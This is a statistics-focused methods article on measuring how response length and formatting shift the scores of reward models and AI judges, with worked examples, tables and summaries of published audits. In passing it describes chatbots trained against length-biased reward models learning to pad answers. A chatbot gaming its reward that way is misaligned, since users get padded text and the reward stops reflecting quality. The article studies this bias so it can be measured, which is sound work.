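# Measuring how response length and other graded text features change the scores of reward models and AI judges

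## Why length is a quantity and not a yes-or-no feature

Developers of language models use two kinds of model to grade text. A reward model, which is trained on human preferences, takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. An AI judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade a response or pick the better of two. Developers mostly use reward models in training, where a chatbot learns to write responses that earn a high reward. They mostly use AI judges in benchmarks, in place of human raters. Most questions about length apply to both, so "scorer" will mean either one.

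Numbers and choices convert into each other. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, as *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) sets out. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that A wins the comparison is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

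A one-point lead thus means a 73 percent chance of winning, and a three-point lead means a 95 percent chance. An AI judge's choices give a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers a model's response to that of a fixed baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the AlpacaEval benchmark, which uses 805 instructions, and then corrects it for length. For each instruction, the judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. A model compared with itself gets 50 percent.

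The same paper compared the baseline model with its own ordinary answers after changing only the prompt. The model's win rate fell to 22.9 percent when the prompt asked it to be concise and rose to 64.3 percent when the prompt asked for as much detail as possible. A developer could therefore move up that leaderboard without improving the model, which is why people audit scorers for length.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer responses are over-represented among the ones human annotators choose. A reward model can therefore learn length as a stand-in for quality, and chatbots trained against it tend to write longer answers as training goes on. Removing the preference entirely does some harm, because people sometimes have good reason to want the longer answer. Balancing the lengths in the training data weakened the link between reward and length, but it also lowered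 the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where annotators favored the longer response. An auditor needs to know how large the length effect is, and over what range of lengths, before deciding what to do about it.

### The effect of a feature that is present or absent

Statisticians define effects through potential outcomes, the results that the same unit would show under each condition. Take a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as an opening greeting. Every response then has two potential scores: $S(1)$ with the greeting and $S(0)$ without it, everything else unchanged. The effect for that response is the difference between them, and the average treatment effect is the mean difference over all the prompts and responses of interest:

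$$\text{ATE} = E[S(1) - S(0)]$$

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) apply this definition to reward models. They treat every feature, including length, as binary "for simplicity", and estimate its effect by having a language model rewrite each response. A method like this is needed because a dataset normally holds only one version of each response. In medicine, the missing outcome can never be observed, but a scorer can grade any text, so the auditor lacks only the other version of the response.

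Subtracting the average score of responses that lack a feature from the average score of those that have it gives a misleading estimate of the feature's effect when the two groups also differ in something else that changes the score. This problem is called confounding. Long answers, for instance, may come from stronger models or respond to prompts on which every model does well. Reber and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a classifier that rates how positive a film review is, a rating that should not depend on length. They resampled a set of reviews in steps, from an even mix to a set in which every positive review was long and every negative one short. The simple difference in average score between long and short reviews changed greatly even though the classifier stayed the same, while their own estimate of length's effect remained near zero.

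The usual way to reduce confounding is to compare answers that are alike in other respects. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 clinical questions from practicing physicians and then grade one another's answers. Their length analysis compared grades from the same judge for answers to the same question, and adjusted for which model wrote each answer and the answer's position in the list. This removes much of the confounding, but a model may still have written more on a particular question because it had more to offer there, and the analysis can't adjust for that difference because nobody measured it.

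Comparing like with like also requires comparable responses at every length being compared, a condition called overlap or positivity. A question about the capital of France, for example, rarely gets a 600-word answer. A regression will still estimate a score for such an answer, but the estimate is extrapolated from other prompts and depends on the formula the analyst chose.

### What a cut point does to a length effect

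To apply the formula above to length, an analyst has to choose a cut point and call everything above it long. Suppose a dataset holds four equally common, otherwise comparable responses of 100, 200, 400 and 800 words, and a scorer gives exactly one point per 100 words. No length effect could be simpler. Two cut points nonetheless give two answers:

| Cut point | Mean score, short | Mean score, long | Effect of being "long" |
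|---|---|---|---|
| 150 words | 1.00 | 4.67 | 3.67 |
| 600 words | 2.33 | 8.00 | 5.67 |

The two figures differ because each compares a different pair of mixtures. There is no confounding here, and a larger sample would not remove the difference.

The measured effect depends on the data as much as on the cut. With the same scorer and a cut at 300 words, the effect is 4.5 points in this dataset and 1.5 points in a second dataset, which has responses of 200, 250, 350 and 400 words. Both datasets have a median of 300 words, so splitting each at its own median would give the same two effects. An auditor who saw only those effects might well conclude that the scorer has three times the length bias on one kind of prompt.

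$S(1)$, the score a response would get if it were long, has no single meaning, because "long" covers both 400 words and 800 words and the scorer treats those differently. This violates a condition called consistency, which *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* describes: a treatment needs one well-defined meaning, or the analyst ends up comparing different treatments under the same label. *Depicting deterministic variables within directed acyclic graphs* explains that collapsing a graded exposure into a yes-or-no one gives a weighted average over its versions, with weights equal to how often each version occurs in the population under study. The reported "length effect" therefore depends partly on how often each length occurs in the dataset.

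Epidemiologists have argued for decades about whether to divide measures of smoking, diet and pollution into groups. *Against quantiles* (Bennette and Vickers, 2012) describes a study of arsenic and bladder cancer that sorted men into four equal groups. Exposure in the top group ran from 0.161 to 17.5 micrograms per gram, so the analysis treated men whose exposure differed a hundredfold as the same. Response lengths can be just as skewed, with most answers fairly short and a few very long. The paper also compares two studies of hospital volume and death after colon surgery, only one of which found an effect. The lowest quarter meant 57 or fewer operations in six years in one study and fewer than 61 in three years in the other, so the findings were hard to reconcile.

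Lamb and White (2015), in *Categorisation of built environment characteristics*, drew two random subsamples of 500 women from one survey of body mass index and nearby supermarkets, and split each into thirds by number of supermarkets. The boundaries differed between the subsamples, so pooling the results gave five groups instead of three, and the pooled results no longer matched the analysis of the full survey. Straight-line fits to the original counts pooled almost perfectly. Datasets for AI judges vary far more than two random subsamples of one survey. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which studies how judges' accuracy changes with length, divided each of its six datasets into quarters by length because some fixed length intervals would have been empty or badly unbalanced. That is sensible within one dataset, but responses in the longest quarter of one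 dataset may be shorter than those in the shortest quarter of another.

Splitting responses into short and long groups also hides the shape of the relationship between length and score. *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* (2020) points out that two averages can't show a curve. If a scorer's scores rise up to 400 words and fall after that, the measured effect of length could be positive, negative or zero, depending on where the groups are split.

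Binary effects do have defenders. Lee, Hubbard and Schuler (2026), in *Bridging binarization*, prove that the cut-point effect answers a definite question, provided there is no unmeasured confounding and both groups occur among every kind of comparable unit. In the case of length, it is the difference between two imagined worlds. In one, every response has a length above the cut; in the other, every response has a length below it; and within the permitted range, lengths keep the relative frequencies they have now:

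$$E[S(\tilde L_{\text{long}})] - E[S(\tilde L_{\text{short}})]$$

where $\tilde L_{\text{long}}$ is a length drawn from the existing ones above the cut, among comparable responses, and $\tilde L_{\text{short}}$ one drawn from those below it. The mixture is then part of the question, and the objection about consistency falls away.

That question may not be the one a decision-maker needs answered. A chatbot service that discarded every draft over 300 words and resampled until it got a shorter one would produce exactly the "short" world, prompt by prompt. An instruction to stay under 300 words probably would not, because answers that would have run to 500 words would bunch just below the limit. Lee and colleagues expect the same bunching among households that face a fine for using too much energy, and they advise against a binary analysis in that case. They also argue that a decision-maker should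 usually compare the restricted world with the current one, not with a world in which everyone is above the cutoff. In their simulation, the first comparison gave 91 and the second gave 202. The defense of binary analysis is therefore valid for a narrow class of decisions, but it does not make effects from different datasets comparable.

Audits still commonly use yes-or-no measures of length. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) takes a judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is the right choice and subtracts its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is. A pair that differs by three words therefore counts as much as one that differs by three hundred. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared concise versions of correct answers to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, with verbose versions averaging 477. All five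 reward models they tested showed a length bias, but an older one rewarded verbosity while several newer ones penalized it. Reporting the two average lengths makes clear what the comparison covers, but the results don't show the effect of going from 171 words to 200.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 50 pairs in which one response was an expansion of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge should have declared a tie. Each judge's score was the share of pairs on which it preferred the longer response minus the share on which it preferred the shorter. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested the same three models among 21 judges, using ordinary pairs from the benchmark MT-Bench, and measured the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. The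 correlations for the three models were 0.001, 0.003 and 0.004, and no judge had one above 0.011.

Reading both numbers as "the verbosity bias of Llama 3.3 70B" would be confusing, because they come from different pairs, different instructions to the judge and different summaries. A correlation has no unit of length. It depends on how widely the lengths in the dataset vary and how much other factors affect the verdict, so you can't convert it to points per word without more information. Norman and colleagues limit their finding to a single set of judging instructions. With the 2,391 comparisons in MT-Bench, chance alone would move a correlation by about 0.02, so the differences among their judges mean little.

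### Choosing a unit

An analyst who treats length as a number has to choose a unit. Choosing a unit means assuming something about how length affects the score, at least when the analyst fits a straight line in that unit.

Measuring length in characters, words or tokens (the word fragments that language models process) implies that each extra unit has the same effect on the score. The 50th extra word would change the score as much as the first, and 100 extra words would change it as much for a 100-word answer as for a 2,000-word one. The three units are nearly proportional in plain English prose, but their ratios vary in code, in tables and across languages. On mixed data, a scorer can therefore look more sensitive to length in one unit than in another.

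Using the logarithm of length assumes that each doubling has the same effect on the score. Ansari and colleagues report their results this way. On the 620 clinical questions, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places better out of eight and scored 0.59 rubric points more. If that pattern held at all lengths, going from 200 to 300 words would add about 0.35 points, and going from 800 to 900 words would add about 0.10. For most scorers, this is probably a better first guess than a fixed effect per word. The effect of doubling can still vary between tasks. When the same eight judges graded simulated consultations with patients, doubling was associated with a gain of 1.66 places for the shortest conversations and 3.00 places for those of six turns. A logarithm can be converted back to a word count, but the count can't be recovered from a label that only records whether an answer falls above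 or below a cut point.

Other analysts measure length relative to a reference point or another response. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) counts characters from a reference length, at which a response gets neither a penalty nor a credit. Changing the reference length shifts this zero point but not the assumed effect per character. Dubois and colleagues, who calculate length-controlled win rates against a baseline, divide the difference in length between a model's response and the baseline's by the standard deviation of such differences. They then apply the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. The formula therefore assumes diminishing returns, with one standard deviation of extra length having 76 percent of the largest possible effect and two having 96 percent. The unit of length also varies, because a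 standard deviation may be 300 characters for one model and 1,000 for another.

Graded features other than length are counts. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold text, and an auditor can count list items in the same way. A linear model assumes that each additional item has the same effect, which is hard to believe at low counts because the first bullet point turns prose into a list, while the tenth only makes the list longer. Many responses have no list, and zero has no logarithm, so the analyst must add a constant to the count before using the usual log transform to model diminishing returns. Lamb and White suggest splitting such a count into two variables, with separate coefficients for zero and for the counts above it, and checking whether the split improves the fit.

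## What else changes when a response is made longer

Even after an analyst has picked a unit, the instruction "set this response to 400 words" doesn't specify which words to add, and two writers would add different ones. Suppose a user asks how to store bread, and the answer is "Keep it in a paper bag at room temperature and eat it within three days." Here are six ways to change the length of that answer.

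| Method | Example | Held fixed | What moves along with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding with filler | "Great question! Many people wonder about this." | The advice | Tone, and the share of words that carry information |
| Restating | "In short, a paper bag on the counter works well." | The advice | Repetition and emphasis |
| Adding true detail | "Bread goes stale faster in a refrigerator." | Accuracy | Completeness and relevance |
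| Adding list items | A bullet point about freezing slices | The existing advice | Content and visual format |
| Truncating | Stopping after "room temperature" | The wording of what remains | Content, and whether the answer seems finished |
| Asking the model to be verbose | "Answer in as much detail as possible" | The question and the model | Potentially everything, including errors |

Other changes made while lengthening a response can affect its score more than the added length does. Soumik had a language model write 50 pairs with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the notation for headings, bullet points and bold text. On the same scale as Soumik's length scores, the net preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who read 30 of the pairs chose markdown only 57 percent of the time.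 An auditor who lengthens a prose answer by adding bullet points could therefore be measuring mostly a preference for bullet points.

Prompting a model for a longer or shorter answer gives the least control over what else changes. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, give the example of changing "What is an apple?" to "What is an apple? Answer in 5 words." (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a chatbot against a reward model.) The new prompt shortens the answer but may also change its content. Likewise, the win rates of AlpacaEval's baseline model with concise and detailed prompts reflect the combined effect of length and everything else the model did differently.

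The consistency condition therefore fails for an exact word count as well as for a label such as "long". *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed, which can mean breastfeeding for a few weeks or many months, with or without supplements.

Epidemiologists disagree about how much this matters. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* quotes Hernán and Taubman, who argue that the outcome for a person "assigned" a body mass index of 20 is too vague to study. Exercise and liposuction can both lower the index, but they may affect mortality differently. The paper objects that under this standard, researchers could not call obesity or high blood pressure a cause of anything and could study only interventions.

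On a strict view, the statement "this reward model has a length bias" is incomplete until the auditor names the edit that made the response longer. Others would still consider it a useful warning. An auditor can settle part of this disagreement by lengthening the same answer to 400 words in three ways (padding, restating and adding detail) and scoring each version. If the scores are close, leaving the edit unnamed does little harm. If they aren't, the auditor should report them separately.

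### The effect of length with and without new content

Write $S(c, \ell)$ for the score of a text with content $c$ and length $\ell$. This is a simplification, since many texts share both. Suppose a response grows from length $\ell_0$ to $\ell_1$ while its content grows from $c$ to $c^+$. The total effect of lengthening splits into two parts:

$$S(c^+,\ell_1)-S(c,\ell_0)=\underbrace{[S(c,\ell_1)-S(c,\ell_0)]}_{\text{length at fixed content}}+\underbrace{[S(c^+,\ell_1)-S(c,\ell_1)]}_{\text{added content}}$$

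Suppose a scorer gives 5.0 to a 200-word answer, 4.6 to the same answer padded to 400 words, and 6.1 to a 400-word version with new detail. The total effect of moving to the detailed version is +1.1. The fixed-content effect, from padding alone, is −0.4, so the added content is worth 1.5. Both "rewards length" and "penalizes length" could accurately describe this scorer. A developer deciding whether a chatbot should give fuller answers needs the total effect, while someone worried that a chatbot will learn to pad its answers needs the fixed-content effect.

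Researchers who study how texts affect readers make a similar distinction. *Text-Transport* (2023) estimates the "natural" effect of an attribute, which includes the effects of whatever usually comes with it. Optimistic writing, for instance, nearly always expresses positive emotion too, and the effect of optimism without that emotion may be hard to interpret. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) aims to estimate the effect of the attribute alone, averaged over all possible variations of the rest of the text. The analyst has to describe the rest of the text well, because leaving out anything important will bias the estimate. For example, an analysis of length that adjusted for topic but not for the number of distinct claims would count the effect of the claims as an effect of length.

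A further difficulty with length is that both brackets in the equation contain $S(c,\ell_1)$, the score of the old content at the new length, and a text with that content and length may not exist. It usually does for small changes, since most 200-word answers can take another 20 words of connecting phrases without saying anything new. But stretching a 60-word answer to 600 words without adding content makes nine-tenths of the text redundant, so no such text could show whether a lower score comes from the length or the repetition. In the other direction, an answer with forty separate facts can't be cut to 50 words without losing some of them.

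Even if two texts have the same content and different lengths, they also differ in density, the amount of information per word. Doubling the length halves the density. A reader who dislikes low density and a reader who dislikes length will therefore prefer the same text in every such pair.

Kim and colleagues picture natural responses as a surface in a space whose dimensions are content and length. An ordinary edit moves along the surface and changes both. A fixed-content edit deliberately leaves the surface and produces a text that a model would be unlikely to write. But the further a rewrite moves from ordinary responses, the less it resembles anything in the scorer's training data, and the less we can infer from its score about the answers real chatbots give.

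### Adding filler and cutting content

Soumik tested both kinds of change on the same five judges. In the 50 expansion pairs described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded answers from an average of 64 words to 178, under instructions to elaborate without adding facts, so the longer response is mostly filler. For another 25 pairs, Soumik truncated thorough answers averaging 485 words to about 40 percent of their length, 182 words on average, ending each at a sentence boundary. In these pairs, the longer response is more complete.

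| Judge | Net preference for the longer response, filler pairs | Share choosing the complete response, truncation pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 1.00 |

GPT-4o and Claude showed no clear preference for filler but almost always chose the complete answer over the truncated one, so length alone can't explain their choices. Llama and the two Gemini models preferred the filler and also chose complete answers over truncated ones. Their results are harder to interpret, because a judge that looked only at length would also choose the complete answers.

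Gemini 2.5 Pro had a net preference of +0.40 for filler, but it chose the complete answer in all 25 truncation pairs, a net preference of +1.00. The longer response was about 2.7 times as long in both sets, so the missing content probably mattered. The stronger preference could also reflect the larger gap in words, which was about 300 in the truncation pairs and 114 in the filler pairs. A truncated answer may also end abruptly, which a judge could notice without weighing either length or content.

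In 16 of the 50 filler pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored each verdict by which response was longer, so in about a third of the set the longer response was the original. With only 50 pairs, the standard error of a net preference can be as large as 0.14, so Claude's net preference of −0.12 is compatible with no preference.

A judge's measured preference for longer responses can also depend on its prompt. When Soumik required step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, GPT-4o's preference for the longer response rose from −0.04 to +0.26, and Claude's rose from −0.12 to +0.06.

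### Length preference as an error and as a sign of completeness

Many researchers treat a preference for length as a defect. Kim and colleagues count a scorer as length-biased when it chooses a longer response whose content is no better. The case for this view is strongest in training, because a chatbot that learns to pad its answers gives users more to read and its operator more tokens to pay for.

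Those who hold the opposing view point out that longer answers often do contain more. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* notes that standard instructions to AI judges list depth and level of detail as things to consider. A judge that follows them will therefore tend to favor longer answers. Hu and co-authors attribute most of the higher win rate of long responses to the information they contain. A scorer that ignored everything correlated with length would also have to ignore completeness. In the truncation pairs, it would have to score an answer with more than half its text missing the same as the full answer.

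I̶t̶ 

A preference for content can go wrong as well.

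## The response curve, its slope and the effect of a large change

Once an auditor has named the edit that changes a response's length, such as padding or adding detail, the response has a potential score at every length that edit can reach. Write $S(\ell)$ for the score it would get at length $\ell$. The mean over all the prompts and responses of interest is the response curve:

$$m(\ell)=E[S(\ell)]$$

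Statisticians call this a dose-response curve. For a feature that is either present or absent, the curve has two points, and the average treatment effect is the difference between them. A curve over hundreds of lengths has no single obvious summary. Analysts use several, which can give length effects of different sizes and even opposite signs.

An invented scorer makes the disagreement easy to see. With length in hundreds of words, let

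$$m(\ell)=0.8\,\ell-0.1\,\ell^2$$

The score rises to a peak of 1.6 at 400 words and falls after that. Suppose the dataset has equal numbers of responses at 100, 200 and 600 words, and every response follows this curve. Then there is no confounding or noise, so any disagreement comes from the choice of summary.

| Current length | Score | Slope per 100 words | Change if 100 words longer | Change if a fifth shorter |
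|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0.7 | +0.6 | +0.5 | −0.12 |
| 200 words | 1.2 | +0.4 | +0.3 | −0.18 |
| 600 words | 1.2 | −0.4 | −0.5 | +0.34 |
| Mean | 1.03 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.01 |

### Slopes, contrasts, shifts and tilts

The slope $m'(\ell)$ is the rate at which the mean score changes as responses grow from length $\ell$. On this curve it equals $0.8-0.2\,\ell$. The average slope takes each response at its own current length $L$ and averages the rates:

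$$E[S'(L)]$$

In the example, the average slope is +0.2 points per 100 words. It describes the effect of a very small change to every response, so adding 10 words to each would raise the mean score by about 0.02 points.

*A sensitivity analysis for the average derivative effect* (2025) warns that positive and negative slopes can cancel. If the longest responses in the example had 900 words instead of 600, the three slopes would be +0.6, +0.4 and −1.0. The average slope would be zero, even though length strongly affects this scorer's scores. Effects can also cancel across prompts. If extra words raise the scores of essays and lower those of short factual answers by the same amount, the response curve is flat even though length affects the score on every prompt.

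The level contrast is the difference in mean score between two stated lengths:

$$m(b)-m(a)$$

The contrast of 600 words with 200 words is 0, because both lengths score 1.2. Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, explain why researchers should distinguish contrasts from slopes. Someone who mistakes a large contrast for a large slope will expect a further increase in the dose to have a large effect, when it may have none. Their main example is a 1983 reform of Medicare, the American health program for older people, which ended a subsidy for hospitals' labor costs. Hospitals with more Medicare patients lost more of the subsidy, so the dose was the share of Medicare patients. The reform raised the ratio of capital to labor by about 18 percent, but most of the effect came at low doses, and the estimated slope was slightly negative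 at most doses. A scorer could likewise rate 400-word answers far above 50-word ones but give no reward for any word after the 150th.

Callaway and colleagues also point out that units with a high dose may respond to it differently than units with a low dose would. For example, long answers may occur mainly on prompts where length raises the score. Comparing them with short answers to other prompts then mixes the effect of length with the difference between prompts, even if all the answers would have scored the same at some minimal length.

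A level contrast imagines every response at one length, then every response at another. Díaz, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Non-parametric causal effects based on longitudinal modified treatment policies*, object that for many exposures no one could bring such a world about. No health program can make everybody exercise for exactly 30 minutes. They study rules that start from what each person already does, such as raising everyone below 30 minutes to 30 and leaving the rest alone. For a rule $d$ that turns a current length $L$ into a new length $d(L)$, the shift effect is

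$$E[S(d(L))-S(L)]$$

The rule can add a constant, multiply by a constant or apply only within a range. The tutorial *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (Hoffman, Salazar-Barreto and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of taking 15 minutes off every operation that lasts more than an hour and doubling the street lights on poorly lit roads. The corresponding rules for text would be "add 100 words" and "cut by a fifth". A 300-word limit is also such a rule if responses that would have been longer stop at exactly 300 words. In the example, that limit raises the mean score by 0.1, because it shortens the 600-word responses to a length that scores 1.5.

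Estimating a shift effect still requires comparable responses at the lengths the rule produces. Adding 100 words to every response in the example gives lengths of 200, 300 and 700 words, and only 200 occurs in the data. Hoffman and colleagues note that a uniform shift always has this problem at the edge of the data. The usual remedy is to exempt the responses at the edge from the shift. In the example, exempting the 600-word responses raises the effect from +0.10 to +0.27, because they are the only ones whose scores fall when words are added. The +0.27 is correct for the narrower rule but doesn't answer the original question, so an auditor who narrows the rule should report the new rule alongside its effect.

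Schindl, Shen and Kennedy (2024), in *Incremental effects for continuous exposures*, avoid the overlap requirement by leaving the doses as they are and changing how often each one occurs. Let $p(\ell\mid x)$ be the current distribution of lengths among responses to prompts of kind $x$. The tilted distribution is

$$q_\delta(\ell\mid x)=\frac{e^{\delta \ell}\,p(\ell\mid x)}{\int e^{\delta t}\,p(t\mid x)\,dt}$$

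The tilted-distribution effect is the mean score under $q_\delta$ minus the current mean score. A positive $\delta$ makes long responses more common: the tilt multiplies a response's relative frequency by $e^\delta$ for each extra 100 words. A length that never occurs for a kind of prompt still has zero frequency after the tilt, so the analyst doesn't need a score for it. Schindl and colleagues apply the method to political advertising, where some ZIP codes would not get heavy advertising under any realistic campaign.

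With $\delta=0.2$, the shares of 100-, 200- and 600-word responses in the example go from a third each to 20, 25 and 55 percent. The mean length rises from 300 to 400 words, and the mean score rises by 0.07. Adding 100 words to every response gives the same mean length but raises the score by 0.10, because this shift creates new lengths instead of only changing the shares of existing ones. A very strong tilt puts almost every response at 600 words, or at 100 words if $\delta$ is negative, so its results approach the value at that end of the response curve.

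*Multivariate incremental effects for continuous treatments* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which uses tilts to study air pollution, lists two criticisms of the method: $\delta$ is hard to interpret, and effects that avoid the overlap condition may correspond to changes nobody can make. The first criticism applies to text too, although an auditor can translate $\delta$ into a change in mean length, as above. If lengths follow a normal distribution with the same spread on every prompt, a tilt has the same effect on the mean score as adding a fixed number of words to every response. The second criticism has less force for text. A regulator cannot resample the air over a city, but a chatbot service can carry out a tilt by sampling several drafts and keeping the long ones more often.

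### Why a small effect does not scale up

An exact identity connects slopes and level contrasts. Adding up the slope over every length between $a$ and $b$ gives the contrast:

$$m(b)-m(a)=\int_a^b m'(t)\,dt$$

*Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World* (Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2024) uses this identity to study economic shocks, such as a surprise change in interest rates, whose effects may also depend on their size. If the curve is a straight line, its slope is the same everywhere and the integral is the slope times the distance. For any other curve, this shortcut fails for at least some pairs of lengths.

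From 200 to 600 words, the slope in the example falls steadily from +0.4 to −0.4 and passes through zero at 400. Responses gain 0.4 points on the way to 400 words and lose 0.4 on the way to 600, which is why the contrast is 0. Someone who knew only the slope at 200 words would make the following predictions:

| Words added to a 200-word response | Prediction from the slope at 200 words | Actual change |
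|---|---|---|
| 20 | +0.08 | +0.076 |
| 100 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| 200 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| 400 | +1.6 | 0 |
| 600 | +2.4 | −1.2 |

The prediction is nearly exact for one added sentence, twice the actual change when the length doubles, and of the wrong sign for the largest rewrite. The error here is $0.1\,\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the change in hundreds of words, so a change ten times as large produces an error a hundred times as large. On other smooth curves, the error also grows roughly with the square of the change for small changes. Estimating the slope at 200 words more precisely does not reduce this error.

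The effect of a shift also depends on its size. Adding 10 words to every response in the example raises the mean score by 0.019, and adding 100 words raises it by 0.1. Adding 200 words leaves it unchanged, and adding 300 lowers it by 0.3. A "length effect" estimated from additions therefore needs to be reported with the number of words added.

The effect of a large change doesn't reliably reveal the slope either. An auditor who compared only 200-word answers with 600-word versions of them would find no difference and might conclude that this scorer ignores length. Yet training a chatbot against the scorer would favor 400-word answers.

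Measuring the slope at more than one length helps a great deal. In the example, the slopes at 200 and 600 words are +0.4 and −0.4, and their average of zero gives the correct contrast. Averaging the slopes at the two ends is exact for any quadratic curve and often a decent approximation for others. Huang and colleagues describe a line of research that extends this idea to the whole curve by estimating the slope at many doses and then integrating it. This approach needs comparable responses at neighboring lengths across the range, which are easier to get than both a 50-word and a 600-word answer to every prompt.

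Extrapolation is safer in a unit that makes the curve straight, such as the logarithm of length when each doubling of length raises the score by the same amount. A level contrast, such as 600 words against 200, is the same comparison in any unit.

An average slope depends on whether length grows by a fixed number of words or by a fixed percentage, and even its sign can differ between the two. If every response in the example grew by one word, the mean score would rise by 0.002. If every response grew by 1 percent, the mean score would fall by 0.003, because the 600-word responses would gain six words each and the 100-word responses only one.

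### What the coefficient of a fitted line measures

Many analysts fit a straight line to scores and lengths and report its slope. The least-squares line for the example's three points has a slope of +0.07 per 100 words, about a third of the average slope. Every score lies exactly on the curve, so the difference isn't due to sampling error.

Kunievsky (2025), in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*, sets out a formula that the economist Shlomo Yitzhaki published in 1996. The fitted slope $b$ is a weighted average of the curve's slopes:

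$$b=\int m'(t)\,w(t)\,dt,\qquad w(t)=\frac{E[L-E[L]\mid L>t]\;P(L>t)}{\mathrm{Var}(L)}$$

The weights are never negative and sum to one. They are largest at the mean length and shrink to zero at the shortest and longest lengths, regardless of where most responses are. In the example, the stretch from 100 to 200 words gets one-seventh of the weight and the stretch from 200 to 600 gets six-sevenths. The score rises by 0.5 points per 100 words over the first stretch and has no net change over the second, so the fitted slope is one-seventh of 0.5, or about 0.07 points per 100 words. Two-thirds of the responses are at 100 or 200 words, where extra words help, but most of the weight falls between 200 and 600 words, where there are no responses.

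Callaway and colleagues derive the same weights for studies that compare changes over time between groups with different doses, and they show that the result also applies to a single dataset with randomly assigned doses. So randomizing the length of responses would remove confounding but not change the weights. In the Medicare data, dropping the hospitals that the reform did not affect cut the regression coefficient by 78 percent, although the slopes for the affected hospitals stayed the same. Audits of list items could easily have the same problem, because many responses have no list. Including or excluding those responses could change the coefficient considerably with no change in the scorer.

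Coefficients from different datasets are hard to compare for the same reason. If the invented scorer graded responses of 100, 200 and 300 words, the fitted slope would be +0.40 instead of +0.07. The average slope would also rise, from +0.20 to +0.40, but an auditor could at least explain that change by the lengths of the responses.

Real datasets contain many prompts, so analysts usually adjust for differences between them. Kunievsky shows that the coefficient then weights each group of comparable responses in proportion to the variance of its lengths. Suppose one prompt has factual answers of 100 and 120 words and another has essays of 300 and 900 words. The variance is 900 times as large for the essays, so one essay prompt counts as much as 900 factual ones. The adjusted coefficient could therefore reflect the essays almost entirely, even in a dataset of mostly factual questions.

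Adjustment can also introduce bias. If an analyst controls for a prompt's difficulty with a straight line, but length rises with difficulty along a curve, the length coefficient includes some of the misfit. Kunievsky finds that this can happen even when difficulty affects the score linearly, if the effect of length is curved. The practical advice is to check how length depends on the control variables before checking how the score depends on them. A separate intercept for each prompt solves the problem for prompt characteristics such as difficulty.

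A more flexible method uses machine learning to predict both the score and the length from the control variables, subtracts the predictions and fits a line to what is left. Lal and Chou (2025), in *Does Residuals-on-Residuals Regression Produce Representative Estimates of Causal Effects?*, show that it doesn't get rid of the weighting. For each response, the method in effect uses the slope at some length between the response's actual length and its predicted one. It then weights that slope by the squared distance between the two. In the example, the predicted length is the mean, 300 words:

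| Actual length | Length at which the slope counts | Slope there | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 200 words | +0.4 | 4/14 |
| 200 words | 250 words | +0.3 | 1/14 |
| 600 words | 450 words | −0.1 | 9/14 |

The weighted average is again +0.07. None of the three slopes is the slope at the response's own length, and the longest third of the responses has almost two-thirds of the weight.

Lal and Chou, at Netflix, also ran a simulation with diminishing returns to the dose. The true average slope was 0.365, but the regression estimated 0.247. With a million observations, its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.247 to 0.249, so it was precisely estimating something other than the average slope. The effect of raising every dose by one whole unit was 0.295. The method is doubly robust, meaning it tolerates errors in one of its two prediction models, but this does not correct the weights.

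They prove that the coefficient equals the average slope when the dose has a straight-line effect, and they call other cases of agreement contrived. "Contrived" seems too strong. With no control variables, the two also agree for any smooth curve if the doses follow a normal distribution, and for any quadratic curve if the doses are symmetric around their mean. In the example, responses of 100, 300 and 500 words would give +0.2 by both methods. But response lengths usually have a long right tail, so auditors can't count on these exceptions.

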